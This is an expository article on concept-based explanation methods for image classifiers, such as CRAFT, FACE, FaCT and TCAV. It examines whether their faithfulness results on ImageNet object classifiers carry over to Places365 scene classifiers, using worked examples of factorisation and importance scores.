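# Concept-based explanations of image classifiers and whether their faithfulness carries over from object to scene datasets

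## Concepts, faithfulness and the two kinds of dataset

A concept-based explanation accounts for an image classifier's output in terms of visual units that a person can recognise, such as a wheel, a window or a striped texture. Pixel heatmaps, the older alternative, show where in an image the evidence lies but not what the classifier recognised there. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the classifier computes. Researchers have tested faithfulness mostly on object classifiers, and there is much less evidence on whether their results hold for classifiers of places, such as bedrooms and bus stations.

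A scene classifier might label a photograph "bedroom", and an explanation method might return three words for it: bed, lamp and curtain. All three objects are in the photograph, but the explanation is faithful to the classifier only if its score for "bedroom" depends on all of them. The classifier could have reached the same label from the bed alone, or from the colour of the walls.

In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) tested a network trained on 205 kinds of place, using images in which people had outlined the objects. They removed one object at a time from each image, always the one whose loss lowered the score for the correct class least, until the network no longer gave the right class. The bed remained in 87% of the bedroom images, the wall in 28% and the window in 21%. This supports "bed" as an explanation, at least for that network. Neither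 lamps nor curtains are among the objects they list.

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) took a different approach in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* and got messier results. They fitted a formula that predicts a scene classifier's output from labels of the objects in each image. Their formula for "bedroom" has 37 weighted concepts. Bed has a weight of +4.2, as expected, but curtain has −0.3, sconce (a wall lamp) has −0.9, and sky has +1.3. A fitted list of concepts can therefore differ from one that sounds sensible. However, these weights record correlations between objects and outputs, so they do not settle what the network computes either.

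### Inside the classifier

Explanation methods usually treat a classifier as two parts that run one after the other. Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, call them the encoder and the classifier head. The encoder turns an image into activations: for each cell of a coarse grid over the image, often seven cells by seven, it computes a long list of numbers. In ResNet-50, a widely used network, the list has 2,048 entries. Averaging over the grid gives a single list, *a*, for the whole image. The head is usually one linear layer, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

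logit of class *i* = wᵢ · *a* + bᵢ

A logit is a class score before the classifier turns it into a probability. The softmax does this conversion by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total over all classes, so the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If "bedroom" has a logit of 9, "living room" has 8 and every other class has far less, the probabilities are about 73% and 27%. Adding 5 to both logits leaves these probabilities practically unchanged. This matters for scenes because one object can raise the logits of many classes together.

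A concept, in this literature, is a human-recognisable visual unit that an explanation uses: an object, a part, a texture, a material or a piece of context. Its counterpart inside the network is a concept vector, a direction in the space of activations. Some methods find concept vectors from labelled examples. Others find them by non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which approximates a table of activations by the product of two smaller tables, one of directions and one of strengths. Either way the method tries to write the activations as a weighted sum of concept vectors, *a* ≈ s₁v₁ + s₂v₂ + … , where each *s* is the strength of one concept in the image. Putting that sum into the formula for the logit gives

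logit of class *i* ≈ s₁(wᵢ · v₁) + s₂(wᵢ · v₂) + … + bᵢ

Each concept contributes to the class score its strength in the image times the agreement between its direction and the class weights. An explanation that names "bed" can mislead in several ways. The vector may respond to pillows, or to anything pale and rectangular, rather than to beds. The name may be right, but the agreement with the "bedroom" weights may be close to zero, so the concept adds little to the score. Or most of the score may come from the part of the activations that the sum of concepts doesn't capture.

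### Faithful and plausible

Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, give the idea of faithfulness a form that one can measure. They take a surrogate, meaning a formula that predicts the classifier's outputs from the explanation alone. The explanation is completely faithful if the surrogate reproduces the classifier's outputs on every possible image. Short of that, the error is the distance *d* between the two outputs, added up over images:

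error = sum over images *x* of *d*(classifier(*x*), surrogate(explanation(*x*)))

The sum can't cover every possible image, so in practice it covers a test set. A faithfulness score therefore depends on the images as well as the explanation and the classifier. Instead of using a separate surrogate, many researchers delete concepts from the network's representation, or insert them into an empty one, and measure how the output changes. They call an explanation "faithful" if it does well on this test.

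Plausibility is a different property. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a 2020 paper on language systems, defines it as how convincing an explanation is to people, and gives the example of a separate component trained on human-written explanations to write its own. If such a component were attached to the bedroom classifier without access to its activations, it would produce "bed, lamp, curtain", and most readers would accept that. If the classifier were then replaced with one that relies on wall colour, the component's output would stay the same, so that output cannot be evidence about how the classifier works. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, also from 2020, adds that an explanation can be convincing even when the model's answer is wrong.

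An explanation can also look wrong and still be faithful. A positive weight for "sky" in an explanation of "bedroom" seems mistaken, but the classifier might really respond to a patch of sky in a window. How plausible an explanation looks is a poor guide to its faithfulness. Kumar and Ahuja scored seven methods on an object classifier and judged none of them faithful, although many produce visually compelling explanations.

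### ImageNet and Places365

ImageNet is the standard dataset of objects. The full database holds some 14 million images, but the name usually refers to the 1,000-class selection made for a yearly contest, which Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. This selection has 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing. The organisers searched for the name of each class and its synonyms on image search engines, in several languages, and showed the results to paid crowd workers with a definition. The workers voted on whether each image contained the object, and the organisers kept the images with a convincing majority. Each image has one label. In 2011 the organisers also dropped classes such as "New Zealand beach" because they are hard to localise, which pushed the collection further towards objects.

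Places365 is the counterpart for places. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2016), in *Places*, started from an existing list of words for places a person can be in. They combined each word with 696 adjectives, such as "messy" and "sunny", in search queries that returned about 60 million images. Crowd workers checked the images in two passes, and in the second they rejected a quarter of the images accepted in the first. A classifier trained on accepted images was then used to find more candidates for the workers to check. Finally, the workers sorted images between easily confused classes, such as art school and art studio. The standard version has 365 classes and 1,803,460 training images, with 50 validation and 900 test images per class.

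Each image here also has one label, which often suits a place poorly. A field can gradually become a forest, and two people may use different words for the same room. The best network that Zhou and colleagues trained on Places365 ranked the labelled class first on only about 55% of test images, and they warn that this accuracy may be ill-defined for many scenes. One photograph labelled "aquarium" was classified as "restaurant" with a probability of 0.213, ahead of "ice cream parlor" at 0.139 and "coffee shop" at 0.138. A faithful explanation of that output has to account for "restaurant", regardless of the label, and "table" or "chair" would hardly be enough, since a coffee shop has those too.

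The difference that matters more for explaining classifiers is what object and scene classes consist of. An object class usually has one main object, whose parts tend to keep a fixed arrangement. Russakovsky and colleagues found that the labelled object fills 35.8% of the image in an average ImageNet class. A scene class such as bedroom consists of a bed, a side table, a lamp, a cabinet, walls, a floor and a ceiling, in an arrangement that varies from room to room. Zhou and colleagues (2014) stressed this variation and the fact that different scenes share the same objects.

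Some shared objects are nearly useless for telling scenes apart. *BORM*, a 2021 model for recognising indoor scenes, assigns each pair of objects a value for how well it singles out particular scenes, with 0.01 for wall and floor and 0.30 for bed and curtain. *Semantic Clustering for Robust Fine-Grained Scene Recognition* (2016) similarly reports that "wall" and "floor" help far less than "pot", "price tag" or "flower" in recognising a flower shop. Both findings concern which objects appear in which scenes, and a given classifier may or may not follow them. They still raise a problem for explanations, because a "wall" concept can be strong in the activations and add to the logits of many indoor classes while hardly changing the probabilities. Whether an explanation should include it depends on whether the aim is to explain the score for "bedroom" or the choice of "bedroom" over "living room".

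The contrast between object and scene datasets is one of degree, because ImageNet already has some of the problems one expects from Places365. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the ImageNet validation images in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. They found that a third of the images have several valid labels, 3.8% contain no object from any of the 1,000 classes, and about 12% of the original labels are wrong. Russakovsky and colleagues had found only 5 errors in 1,500 test images, but Volkov and colleagues revised the class definitions and took more care over look-alike species, which probably explains part of the gap. The original label often does not name the most prominent object, and a few classes are effectively places. For example, an image labelled "barbershop" also shows a television, a vase and a wall clock.

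Networks trained on object images and networks trained on scene images also differ in what their units respond to. Zhou and colleagues compared an existing ImageNet network with a places network of the same architecture by asking crowd workers to name what the images that most strongly activated each unit had in common. The ImageNet network had more units for parts of objects, while the places network had more for whole objects and scenes. A concept useful for explaining one network may have no clear counterpart in the other.

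### Four meanings of transfer

The claim that a faithfulness result "transfers" from ImageNet to Places365 can mean four different things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Carrying over can mean that a method's score stays high when someone runs the method afresh on a scene classifier. Akash and colleagues tested four methods this way. Their own, which fits concept vectors to names that a language model proposes, scored 0.902 on ImageNet and 0.880 on Places365 in a test that removes the most important concepts (higher is better). The Places365 run used the same method with a new classifier, new images, and new concept vectors and names. Such a result supports the method but doesn't justify reusing a concept vector, or a list of concepts, from the ImageNet run.

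Faithfulness carrying over can mean that the ranking of methods stays the same, which matters to someone choosing between them. The ranking doesn't depend on how high the scores are overall, so it can survive a drop in every score or change while they all stay fairly high. In the same experiment, on a test that restores concepts to an empty representation, a method called CRAFT beat one called ICE on ImageNet, 0.918 to 0.907, but lost to it on Places365, 0.868 to 0.887. The gaps are narrow and each dataset had a different network, so the swap is weak evidence, but it does show that the order on scenes can't simply be assumed to match the order on objects.

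A third meaning is that explanations of a single classifier agree when they come from different images. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained one Places365 classifier twice, using two probe datasets (collections of images with labelled objects), ADE20K and Pascal. For "bedroom", the concepts with the largest weights were bed, cup, tapestry, lamp and blind from ADE20K, and bed, frame, wood, sofa and bedclothes from Pascal. Only bed is on both lists. The lamp in the opening example is only on the ADE20K list, and the curtain is on neither. A high score for either list on its own images would not have revealed this disagreement. Anyone auditing a particular classifier to report what it relies on needs this kind of agreement more than a good ranking.

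Finally, it can mean that one concept vocabulary, the list of concepts an explanation may use, serves both datasets. The vocabularies of Akash and colleagues cannot show this, because the language model wrote a new one for every class; "maple neck" and "tuning pegs", for example, were written for the electric guitar class. The two kinds of dataset also need concepts at different levels. Desk, television and window shade are classes in ImageNet but concepts in an explanation of a room, so a vocabulary made of the parts of such objects is too fine-grained for scenes. Methods that depend on labelled images are more strictly limited, since they can use only labelled concepts. If "bed" is missing from the vocabulary, no such method can return it for a bedroom, however well it scored on ImageNet.

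## Discovering concepts without labels

Concept discovery methods need no labelled vocabulary. They search the classifier's activations for recurring patterns and return each one as a concept vector, along with the image regions where it is strongest. A person then looks at those regions and names the concept, for example "bed" or "window".

Most of these methods follow the same procedure. The user collects images of one class, cuts them into regions and runs the regions through the encoder to get a table of activations with one row per region. An algorithm groups the rows or factorises the table to obtain concept vectors. A score then ranks the concepts by their effect on the classifier's output. In *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) treats this procedure as two older problems: extracting concepts is dictionary learning, the search for a small set of building blocks that add up to the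 data, and scoring them is attribution, which heatmaps do for pixels. The two steps can fail separately, so a method may find the right concepts but rank them wrongly.

The main methods differ in the choices they make along the way:

| Method | Image regions | Grouping | Importance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE (Automatic Concept-based Explanations) | segments, enlarged and padded | clustering | TCAV |
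| ICE (Invertible Concept-based Explanations) | cells of the activation grid | NMF | TCAV |
| CRAFT (Concept Recursive Activation Factorization) | square crops, enlarged | NMF, repeated at earlier layers | total Sobol index |
| MCD (Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery) | cells of the activation grid | clustering into subspaces | share of the logit |
| HU-MCD (Human-Understandable MCD) | masks from a segmentation model | clustering into subspaces | share of the logit |
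| FACE (Faithful Automatic Concept Extraction) | square crops | NMF with a penalty for changed predictions | total Sobol index |

### Choosing images and cutting them up

In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues collect the images that the classifier assigns to a class, whatever their labels, because they want to understand the classifier rather than the people who labelled the data. In one example, an ImageNet network classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as "shovel". CRAFT traced the mistake to two concepts, dirt and ski pants, which are common in pictures of people clearing snow. The researchers could have missed such biases if they had used only correctly classified images.

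*FACE* (Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2025) uses only correctly classified images, at least 1,000 for each class. This makes later tests easier to interpret, since accuracy starts at 100%. But Zhou and colleagues' best Places365 network is only 55% accurate on scenes, so the same rule would leave almost half of its decisions unexplained.

Cutting up images is awkward because most networks expect a full rectangular picture. ACE divides an image into segments of adjoining, similar-looking pixels, enlarges each one to the input size and fills the space around it with a uniform colour. This distorts the segment's proportions and scale, and the filler colour can itself affect the activations. CRAFT instead enlarges square crops, which Fel and colleagues argue does less harm because current networks already see many crops during training.

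ICE and MCD avoid the problem by running the whole image through the network once and treating each cell of the activation grid as a region, so nothing needs to be enlarged or padded. However, the resulting concept maps are blocky and often cut across objects. Fel and colleagues also object that ICE ties concepts to positions, so that grass at the top of an image counts as a different concept from grass at the bottom.

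HU-MCD returns to segments but gets them from the Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose network that outlines the objects and parts in a photograph. In *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues keep every mask that covers at least 1% of the image. To avoid filling the area outside the mask with a colour, they pass the mask through the classifier together with the image, and at each layer after the first they discard activations that come only from outside the mask.

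Better outlines made the concepts much easier to recognise. In a survey of 41 people, Grobrügge and colleagues highlighted a region of a test image and asked which of five concepts from the same class it belonged to. Participants chose correctly 70% of the time for HU-MCD, 43% for ACE and 31% for MCD. Participants found about half of MCD's concepts recognisable individually, but those within a class looked too similar to tell apart. The survey used ten ImageNet classes, such as zebra and container ship, whose images usually have one main object to outline.

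### Factorising a table by hand

Clustering in the manner of ACE assigns each segment to exactly one concept. A crop that shows the foot of a bed and some floor has to count as one or the other. NMF allows it to be both. Call the table of activations *A*, with one row per crop, and look for a table of strengths *S* and a table of concept vectors *V* whose product comes as close to *A* as possible:

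minimise ½‖A − SV‖² with every entry of S and V at least zero

The double bars with the square mean the sum of the squared differences over all entries. The number of concepts, which the user sets in advance, is usually far smaller than the number of activations. Here is an invented table for four bedroom crops with three activations each:

| Crop | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| bed only | 2 | 1 | 0 |
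| bed and floor | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| floor only | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| mostly bed, some floor | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose there are two concepts. Non-negative numbers cannot cancel, so any concept present in the first crop must have a zero in the third place, and any concept present in the third crop must have a zero in the first place. One concept must therefore be proportional to (2, 1, 0) and the other to (0, 2, 6). Their lengths are arbitrary, so we can take v₁ = (2, 1, 0) and v₂ = (0, 1, 3).

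In the last crop, a₁ = 4 can only come from v₁, so v₁ must have a strength of 2. Similarly, a₃ = 3 can only come from v₂, so v₂ must have a strength of 1. Together they give a₂ = 2 + 1 = 3, as required. The strengths of v₁ and v₂ in the four crops are (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 2) and (2, 1), and the error is zero.

Real tables don't fit exactly. If a₂ in the last crop were 4 instead of 3, the best strengths for that crop, with the concept vectors held fixed, would be about 2.18 and 1.08, and the squared differences would add up to 0.73. CRAFT finds the concepts in a new image the same way, by fitting strengths to fixed concept vectors. An algorithm learns the concept vectors by alternating between fitting the strengths with the vectors fixed and fitting the vectors with the strengths fixed, until the error stops falling. The result may be only a local optimum.

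It may also not be the only solution. If we delete the crop that shows only floor from the original table, the vectors v₁ = (2, 1, 0) and v₂ = (2, 2, 3) reproduce the three remaining crops exactly, with strengths (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The concepts are now "bed" and "bed with floor" instead of "bed" and "floor", and the objective doesn't favour either pair. Fel and colleagues note that the factorisation is generally not unique. This may be a bigger problem for scenes than for objects, because a method can separate two things that nearly always appear together only if some crops show one without the other.

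CRAFT can partly separate concepts that mix several things. Near the output, a network tends to merge everything that belongs to one class, so a concept found there may be mixed. Fel and colleagues take the 10% of crops in which such a concept is strongest and factorise their activations again at an earlier layer, which splits the concept into sub-concepts. To test this, they asked people to spot the odd one out among five crops. Accuracy rose from 61% to 67% among non-experts and from 70% to 75% among machine-learning experts, though the experts' gain was not statistically significant.

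MCD represents each concept as a low-dimensional plane, or subspace, rather than a single direction. It clusters the activations so that each cluster lies close to one such subspace, then uses principal component analysis to find the few directions that best describe each cluster. A "floor" concept could therefore cover a range from pale wood to dark carpet. A final subspace holds whatever the concepts miss, so the contributions of all the subspaces add up exactly to the logit. The sum would be exact even if the concepts explained little, so the completeness of the explanation depends on how much of the total comes from the concepts rather than from this final subspace.

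### Scoring importance

A concept can be strongly present in every crop without affecting the classifier's output. ACE and ICE score a concept's importance with TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which uses gradients to measure how the class score responds to a tiny step along the concept vector. Fel and colleagues object that these gradients are noisy, and more so in layers further from the output.

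They use the total Sobol index instead, a measure from sensitivity analysis. CRAFT multiplies the strength of each concept by a random number between 0 and 1, passes the altered activations through the rest of the network and records the output. It does this many times. The index for a concept *i* is

Sᵢ = (average variance of the output when only concept *i* varies) / (variance of the output when all concepts vary)

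where the average runs over the settings of the other concepts. The index therefore includes the effect of a concept in combination with others.

Suppose the classifier has a linear head, and that "bed" at full strength adds 3 to the bedroom logit while "floor" adds 1. If each concept's strength is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, it has a variance of 1/12, so the two concepts produce variances of 9/12 and 1/12 in the logit, and their indices are 0.9 and 0.1. Squaring the contributions exaggerates the lead of the largest one and removes the sign. If "sky" subtracted 3 from the bedroom logit, it would have the same index as a "bed" that added 3, so a reader cannot tell from the index whether a concept counts for or against the class.

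Fel and colleagues tested more than 100,000 images and found that the class score fell faster when they removed concepts in order of Sobol index than in order of TCAV score. This supports the Sobol ranking, but it does not show that the concepts capture everything the classifier uses, because the index only measures variation in the reconstructed activations.

### Adding the predictions to the objective

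Ordinary NMF tries to reproduce the activations and takes no account of the classifier head. Bhusal and colleagues built FACE to correct this. Let *p* be the classifier's probabilities for the original activations and *q* its probabilities for the reconstruction *SV*. FACE solves

minimise ½‖A − SV‖² + λ · KL(p‖q) with every entry of S and V at least zero

The Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is the sum over classes of pᵢ · ln(pᵢ/qᵢ), and it is zero only if the two sets are identical. The number λ is the weight of this term. The algorithm keeps the encoder and the head fixed while it adjusts the strengths and concept vectors in small steps, resetting any negative entry to zero.

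The added term matters because a small error in the activations can change the prediction if it lies in a direction to which the head is sensitive. The earlier bedroom image had logits of 9 for "bedroom" and 8 for "living room", which give probabilities of 73% and 27%. Suppose the head takes 500 activations as input, the reconstruction misses each by 0.04, and the weights for the two classes differ by 0.1 at every activation. If every miss favours "living room", the gap between the logits shifts by 500 × 0.04 × 0.1 = 2, from +1 to −1. The classifier then gives "living room" a probability of 73%, although the mean squared error is only 0.0016.

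That is the worst case for an error of this size. If the misses had random signs, the gap would typically shift by about 0.09 and the prediction would hardly change. For a fixed linear head, the size of the error and the size of the weights limit how much the logits can change, although the limit is often too loose to be useful. Bhusal and colleagues therefore go too far when they claim that a low reconstruction error gives no control over predictions.

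Their measurements support the weaker claim. With a ResNet-34 network on ImageNet, ICE had the lowest mean squared error of the three methods, 0.296, and the highest KL, 0.359. FACE had the highest error, 0.497, and the lowest KL, 0.220. CRAFT came between them on both. In another test, they replaced the activations of correctly classified images with reconstructions. For the "train" class of COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs, accuracy fell to 40% with CRAFT and stayed at 100% with FACE.

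#### What the bound guarantees

Bhusal and colleagues back the method with Pinsker's inequality:

‖p − q‖₁ ≤ √(2 · KL(p‖q))

The left side is the sum of the absolute changes in probability over all classes, so it lies between 0 and 2. In the bedroom example it is 0.92, and the KL of 0.46 gives a bound of 0.96. A KL of 0.46 therefore allows a complete reversal of the two classes, and it is about the same as FACE's average of 0.458 on COCO with the same network. FACE still kept the right class in the reconstruction test, but the bound does not guarantee this.

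The inequality guarantees that the top class stays the same only if its lead over the second exceeds √(2 · KL). At FACE's ImageNet average of 0.220, the lead has to exceed 0.66. Many object images probably meet this condition, but scenes often will not. In the aquarium photograph from Places365, "restaurant" led "ice cream parlor" by 0.213 to 0.139. To guarantee that "restaurant" stays the top class, the KL would have to be below 0.003, about 1/80 of FACE's ImageNet average.

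A small KL also doesn't show that the concepts are the right ones. In the table with the floor-only crop deleted, "bed" and "floor" give the same reconstruction as "bed" and "bed with floor", so the KL is zero for both pairs. The bound compares the original activations with a reconstruction that uses all the concepts, so it doesn't limit what happens when someone removes one. Bhusal and colleagues argue that the KL term also makes the output respond almost linearly to changes in concept strength, but Pinsker's inequality doesn't imply that.

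If the only likely classes for a scene are indoor ones, FACE's reconstruction can leave out a "wall" concept that raises all their logits equally, because the omission causes almost no increase in KL. FACE is therefore better at explaining why a classifier chose one room over another than at explaining the bedroom logit itself. Bhusal and colleagues also tried penalising squared differences between logits, which would penalise this omission. On ImageNet, this scored lower than KL (0.824 against 0.891) in their concept deletion test (C-Del), which measures how far accuracy falls as the most important concepts are removed.

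#### How much the added term does

The bound is only as tight as the KL that FACE reaches, and Bhusal and colleagues say that λ controls this. Their ImageNet sweep fits poorly with that claim. The mean KL was 0.302 both at λ = 10⁻²⁵, where the KL penalty is far too small to have any effect, and at 10⁻⁵, the value they used for ImageNet in a later experiment. It rose to 0.420 at λ = 0.1 and 1.744 at 10⁵. If the algorithm found the true minimum each time, a heavier KL penalty could never produce a higher KL. Bhusal and colleagues attribute the poor results at large λ to the difficulty of matching probabilities over 1,000 classes.

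FACE's starting point may matter more than its KL term. FACE starts from a structured first guess, computed from the table of activations, instead of random numbers. For the class "golf", this change alone lowered the KL from 1.49 to 0.09 and raised C-Del from 0.39 to 0.92, so it may explain some of FACE's advantage over CRAFT and ICE. Other evidence suggests that the KL term does matter. Replacing it with another penalty changed C-Del, and the FACE paper reports that a small λ improves faithfulness. That report is hard to reconcile with a KL that stays the same to three decimals.

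Anyone who applies FACE to a scene classifier will have to choose λ again. Bhusal and colleagues used 10⁻⁵ for ImageNet and COCO but 10⁵ for a four-class dataset of celebrity faces, and they recommend tuning it for each dataset.

### Three assumptions that scenes may break

Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, criticise earlier methods for assuming that concepts belong to one class, cover a small area and match what people expect. They tested their alternative on ImageNet and on photographs of birds. The claims about scenes below are therefore inferences, except where a finding is cited.

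#### One class at a time

Running CRAFT or FACE separately on each Places365 class, with the 25 concepts per class that Bhusal and colleagues use, would produce 9,125 concept vectors. Bedrooms, living rooms and hotel rooms would each get a separate "floor" concept, with nothing to link them. A "floor" concept ranked near the top for bedrooms would look like evidence for "bedroom", although the same floor might support "living room" just as much.

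Parchami-Araghi and colleagues show an example of this on ImageNet. They used CRAFT to explain why a network might confuse basketball with volleyball, and it returned what looks like the same floor concept twice, once for each sport. A reader can guess that the two concepts are the same, but the explanation doesn't establish it. The problem should be worse in scene datasets, where dozens of kinds of room can have similar floors. Not every method has to have this problem, however. Grobrügge and colleagues point out that HU-MCD can also take images from the whole training set, although they tested it class by class.

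#### Small areas

FACE cuts images into crops of 64 by 64 pixels, about 8% of a standard 224-by-224 input, which is large enough to show a dog's ear or a truck's wheel. A crop from the middle of a floor shows only wood grain, which could also come from a table or a door, and a crop of clear sky might pass for a painted wall. Magnifying the crop removes cues about the size of objects, and the crop doesn't show how the room is arranged. Bhusal and colleagues found that crops larger than about 60 pixels gave better scores, but they tested this on ImageNet and COCO.

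FACE fits its KL term to predictions on crops, but the class a network assigns to a patch of bare floor may have little to do with how it classifies the room. Concepts that preserve predictions on such patches need not preserve the prediction the user wants explained.

Segment Anything can outline a whole floor, so HU-MCD should handle large surfaces better, but its settings still reflect images with one main object. It shrinks any mask that covers more than 25% of the image to prevent the outline of a large background from revealing the object in front. In a scene, a mask that large may be the sky or the floor, and its edges may be informative. HU-MCD's 1% minimum mask size would also exclude a small lamp or a distant road sign.

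#### What people expect

ACE discards clusters that look like outliers, such as those found in only one image. Segment Anything learned from outlines that people drew, so it tends to produce regions that people recognise. These choices make the concepts easier to interpret, but a classifier can also use cues that nobody would outline. For scenes, these might include the colour of the light, the height of the camera or the line where the wall meets the ceiling. HU-MCD would put such cues in its leftover subspace, and Grobrügge and colleagues' faithfulness test excludes the segments that align best with that subspace.

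FACE relies less on this assumption. For images of rabbits, it ranked the fur of the body first, while CRAFT ranked the head first. For grey-haired celebrities, CRAFT picked out the hair and FACE picked out facial features. Bhusal and colleagues take this as a sign that the classifier does not work as a person would expect. They did not test whether people can understand FACE's concepts, which they list as a limitation.

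### Sharing concepts across classes

FaCT (Faithful Concept Traces), the method of Parchami-Araghi and colleagues, uses one set of concepts for all classes. It finds them with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to squeeze activations through a long list of mostly zero strengths and then recover them. For an activation vector *a*, it computes

s = ReLU(Ea), then a ≈ s₁v₁ + s₂v₂ + …

where *E* is a table of learned weights and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. As in NMF, the activations become a sum of concept vectors with non-negative strengths. But FaCT learns 8,192 or 16,384 concepts from the whole ImageNet training set and, in most versions, lets only 8, 16 or 32 of them be active at each position in the image. "Wheel" can then be one concept for school buses and minivans, and "floor" could in principle be one concept for every room.

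The concepts also vary in size, and the researchers' examples include a bicycle helmet, a shoreline and bathroom tiles. Training also produces some flawed concepts, which are either never active or active almost everywhere. At earlier layers, a few concepts contributed to every decision, and accuracy collapsed when the researchers deleted them. They suspect that these concepts store the average activation. A concept can therefore be essential to the classifier without explaining why it preferred one class to another.

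#### Contributions that add up

The methods described so far leave the classifier as it is and explain it from outside. FaCT places the autoencoder inside the network, so that the later layers receive only the reconstruction. Those layers are B-cos layers, a design that drops the usual constants and scales each output by how well the input lines up with the weights:

output = (w · x) · |cos(w, x)|^(B−1)

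Here *w* has length 1 and *B* is a fixed setting. For any given image, the scaling factor is a number, so a stack of such layers reduces to a single weighted sum. The logit is then exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions, even if the autoencoder is several layers before the output.

In one example, the model classified a basketball image as volleyball. Four concepts contributed to the logits for both classes: the ball, the jerseys, bare limbs and a person in a sports shirt. Two other concepts each contributed to only one. This directly explains why the model chose one class over the other, which is also what an explanation needs to do for similar rooms.

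The weights in the exact sum depend on the image and on which concepts are active, so deleting a concept that contributes 2 points may not lower the logit by exactly 2. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues checked the contributions by deleting concepts in order of importance, and the logit fell faster than when Sobol indices or gradients set the order. The comparison put Sobol indices at a disadvantage because, with so many concepts, even a coarse estimate took more than 32,000 passes through the network for each image.

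FaCT is also a different classifier from the B-cos network it starts with, and its accuracy on ImageNet is up to 3% lower. Someone auditing an existing Places365 classifier therefore cannot use FaCT's contributions to explain it. They would have to replace it with a FaCT model and explain that model instead.

#### Measuring consistency

A shared concept is of little use if it responds to floors in one image and faces in another. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues therefore propose the C²-score, which measures whether a concept responds to similar things across images without needing anyone to label them. They run each image through DINOv2, a separate vision network, and average its features over the pixels where the concept is active. This gives a vector *e* for each image. They then compare the images in pairs:

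consistency = sum over pairs of different images I, J of S_I · S_J · cos(e_I, e_J)

*S* is the concept's activation in an image, scaled so that the values add up to 1 over all images. The C²-score is the average consistency of the concepts minus the consistency of a made-up concept that highlights random regions.

The subtraction lowers the score much more for concepts that apply to only one class. Random regions had a consistency of about 0.0005 across all of ImageNet but 0.40 within a single class, because DINOv2 produces similar features for images of the same class. A concept with a consistency of 0.6 therefore scores almost 0.6 if it applies to all classes but only 0.2 if it applies to one. FaCT's concepts scored 0.37, against 0.09 for the individual channels of the same kind of network. The score also agreed to some extent with human judgement. In a survey, all 38 participants' rankings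 of concepts correlated positively with it, and for 20 of them the correlation was above 0.7.

A concept can respond to floors every time and still have no effect on any logit, so consistency does not establish faithfulness. Scene datasets would also need their own random baseline. Photographs of different rooms share walls, floors and furniture, so random regions from a collection of interiors may resemble each other more than random regions from ImageNet do. With the ImageNet baseline, a vague "indoor surface" concept could look more consistent than it is.

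## Choosing the labelled images that define the concepts

Discovery methods return concepts that a person still has to name. For supervised methods, the user supplies a probe dataset in which people have already labelled concepts such as beds, floors and dogs, and the method looks for those concepts in the classifier. The probe images usually come from outside the classifier's training set, because few large training sets have concept labels. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that the choice of probe dataset limits an explanation to concepts its users were already looking for. The choice can also change the result for a concept that several datasets label.

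### Three ways to use the labels

TCAV, which ACE and ICE borrow to score discovered concepts, normally starts from labelled images. The user runs images with the concept and images without it through the encoder and fits a linear separator to the activations. This is a vector *v* and a constant *b* for which *v* · *a* + *b* is positive if the image shows the concept and negative if it doesn't. The vector *v* is the concept vector. The sensitivity of the logit of class *i* to the concept is then

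sensitivity = ∇hᵢ(a) · v

Here hᵢ is the part of the network that turns the activations *a* into the logit, and its gradient ∇hᵢ(a) is the rate at which the logit changes with each activation. The TCAV score is the share of images with a positive sensitivity. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) and *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware* (Piratla, Heo and colleagues, 2023) both define it this way.

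A score of 0.9 for "bed" means that in 90% of the images, slightly more "bed" would raise the bedroom logit, but it doesn't show by how much. The score is even coarser at the last layer before a linear head, where the gradient is the list of class weights wᵢ. These weights are the same for every image, so a single concept vector can score only 0 or 1.

Network Dissection labels individual units of the network. For each image, it enlarges the unit's activation map to the size of the image, keeps the areas above a threshold and compares them with the regions that people labelled. The measure is intersection over union (IoU):

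IoU = (area both active and labelled) / (area active, labelled or both)

A unit is named after the concept with the highest IoU. Guan, Lécué and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge-Aware Neuron Interpretation for Scene Classification*, describe a ResNet-18 unit that counts as a water detector with an IoU of 0.14. The usual minimum is 0.04, so a named unit may match its concept loosely.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues introduced the method in *Network Dissection* (2017) and used it to compare networks trained on different data. Networks trained on places had units for more distinct concepts than those trained on ImageNet. They suggested that because a scene consists of many objects, a network that recognises scenes may benefit from detecting them. This agrees with what Zhou and colleagues had found in 2014 by asking crowd workers. The networks are old now. The number of concepts found also depends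 on the probe dataset, and many of the labelled images were photographs of scenes, which may have made the units of a scene network easier to match.

A sparse linear model can be fitted without access to the network's internals. Ramaswamy and colleagues obtained their 37-concept formula for "bedroom" this way, using logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which grows with the absolute size of each weight and so pushes most weights to exactly zero.

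### Two probe datasets, one classifier

Most studies take their labels from Broden, the collection that Bau and colleagues assembled for Network Dissection. It combines four datasets and has almost 1,200 concepts, including objects, parts, colours, textures and scenes. Two of the four datasets, ADE20K and Pascal, have labels for objects and parts. ADE20K's 19,733 images mostly show whole scenes, while Pascal's 10,103 images come from an object recognition contest. ADE20K's bedrooms are full views of the room, but a Pascal "bedroom" tends to be a person or an animal asleep on a bed.

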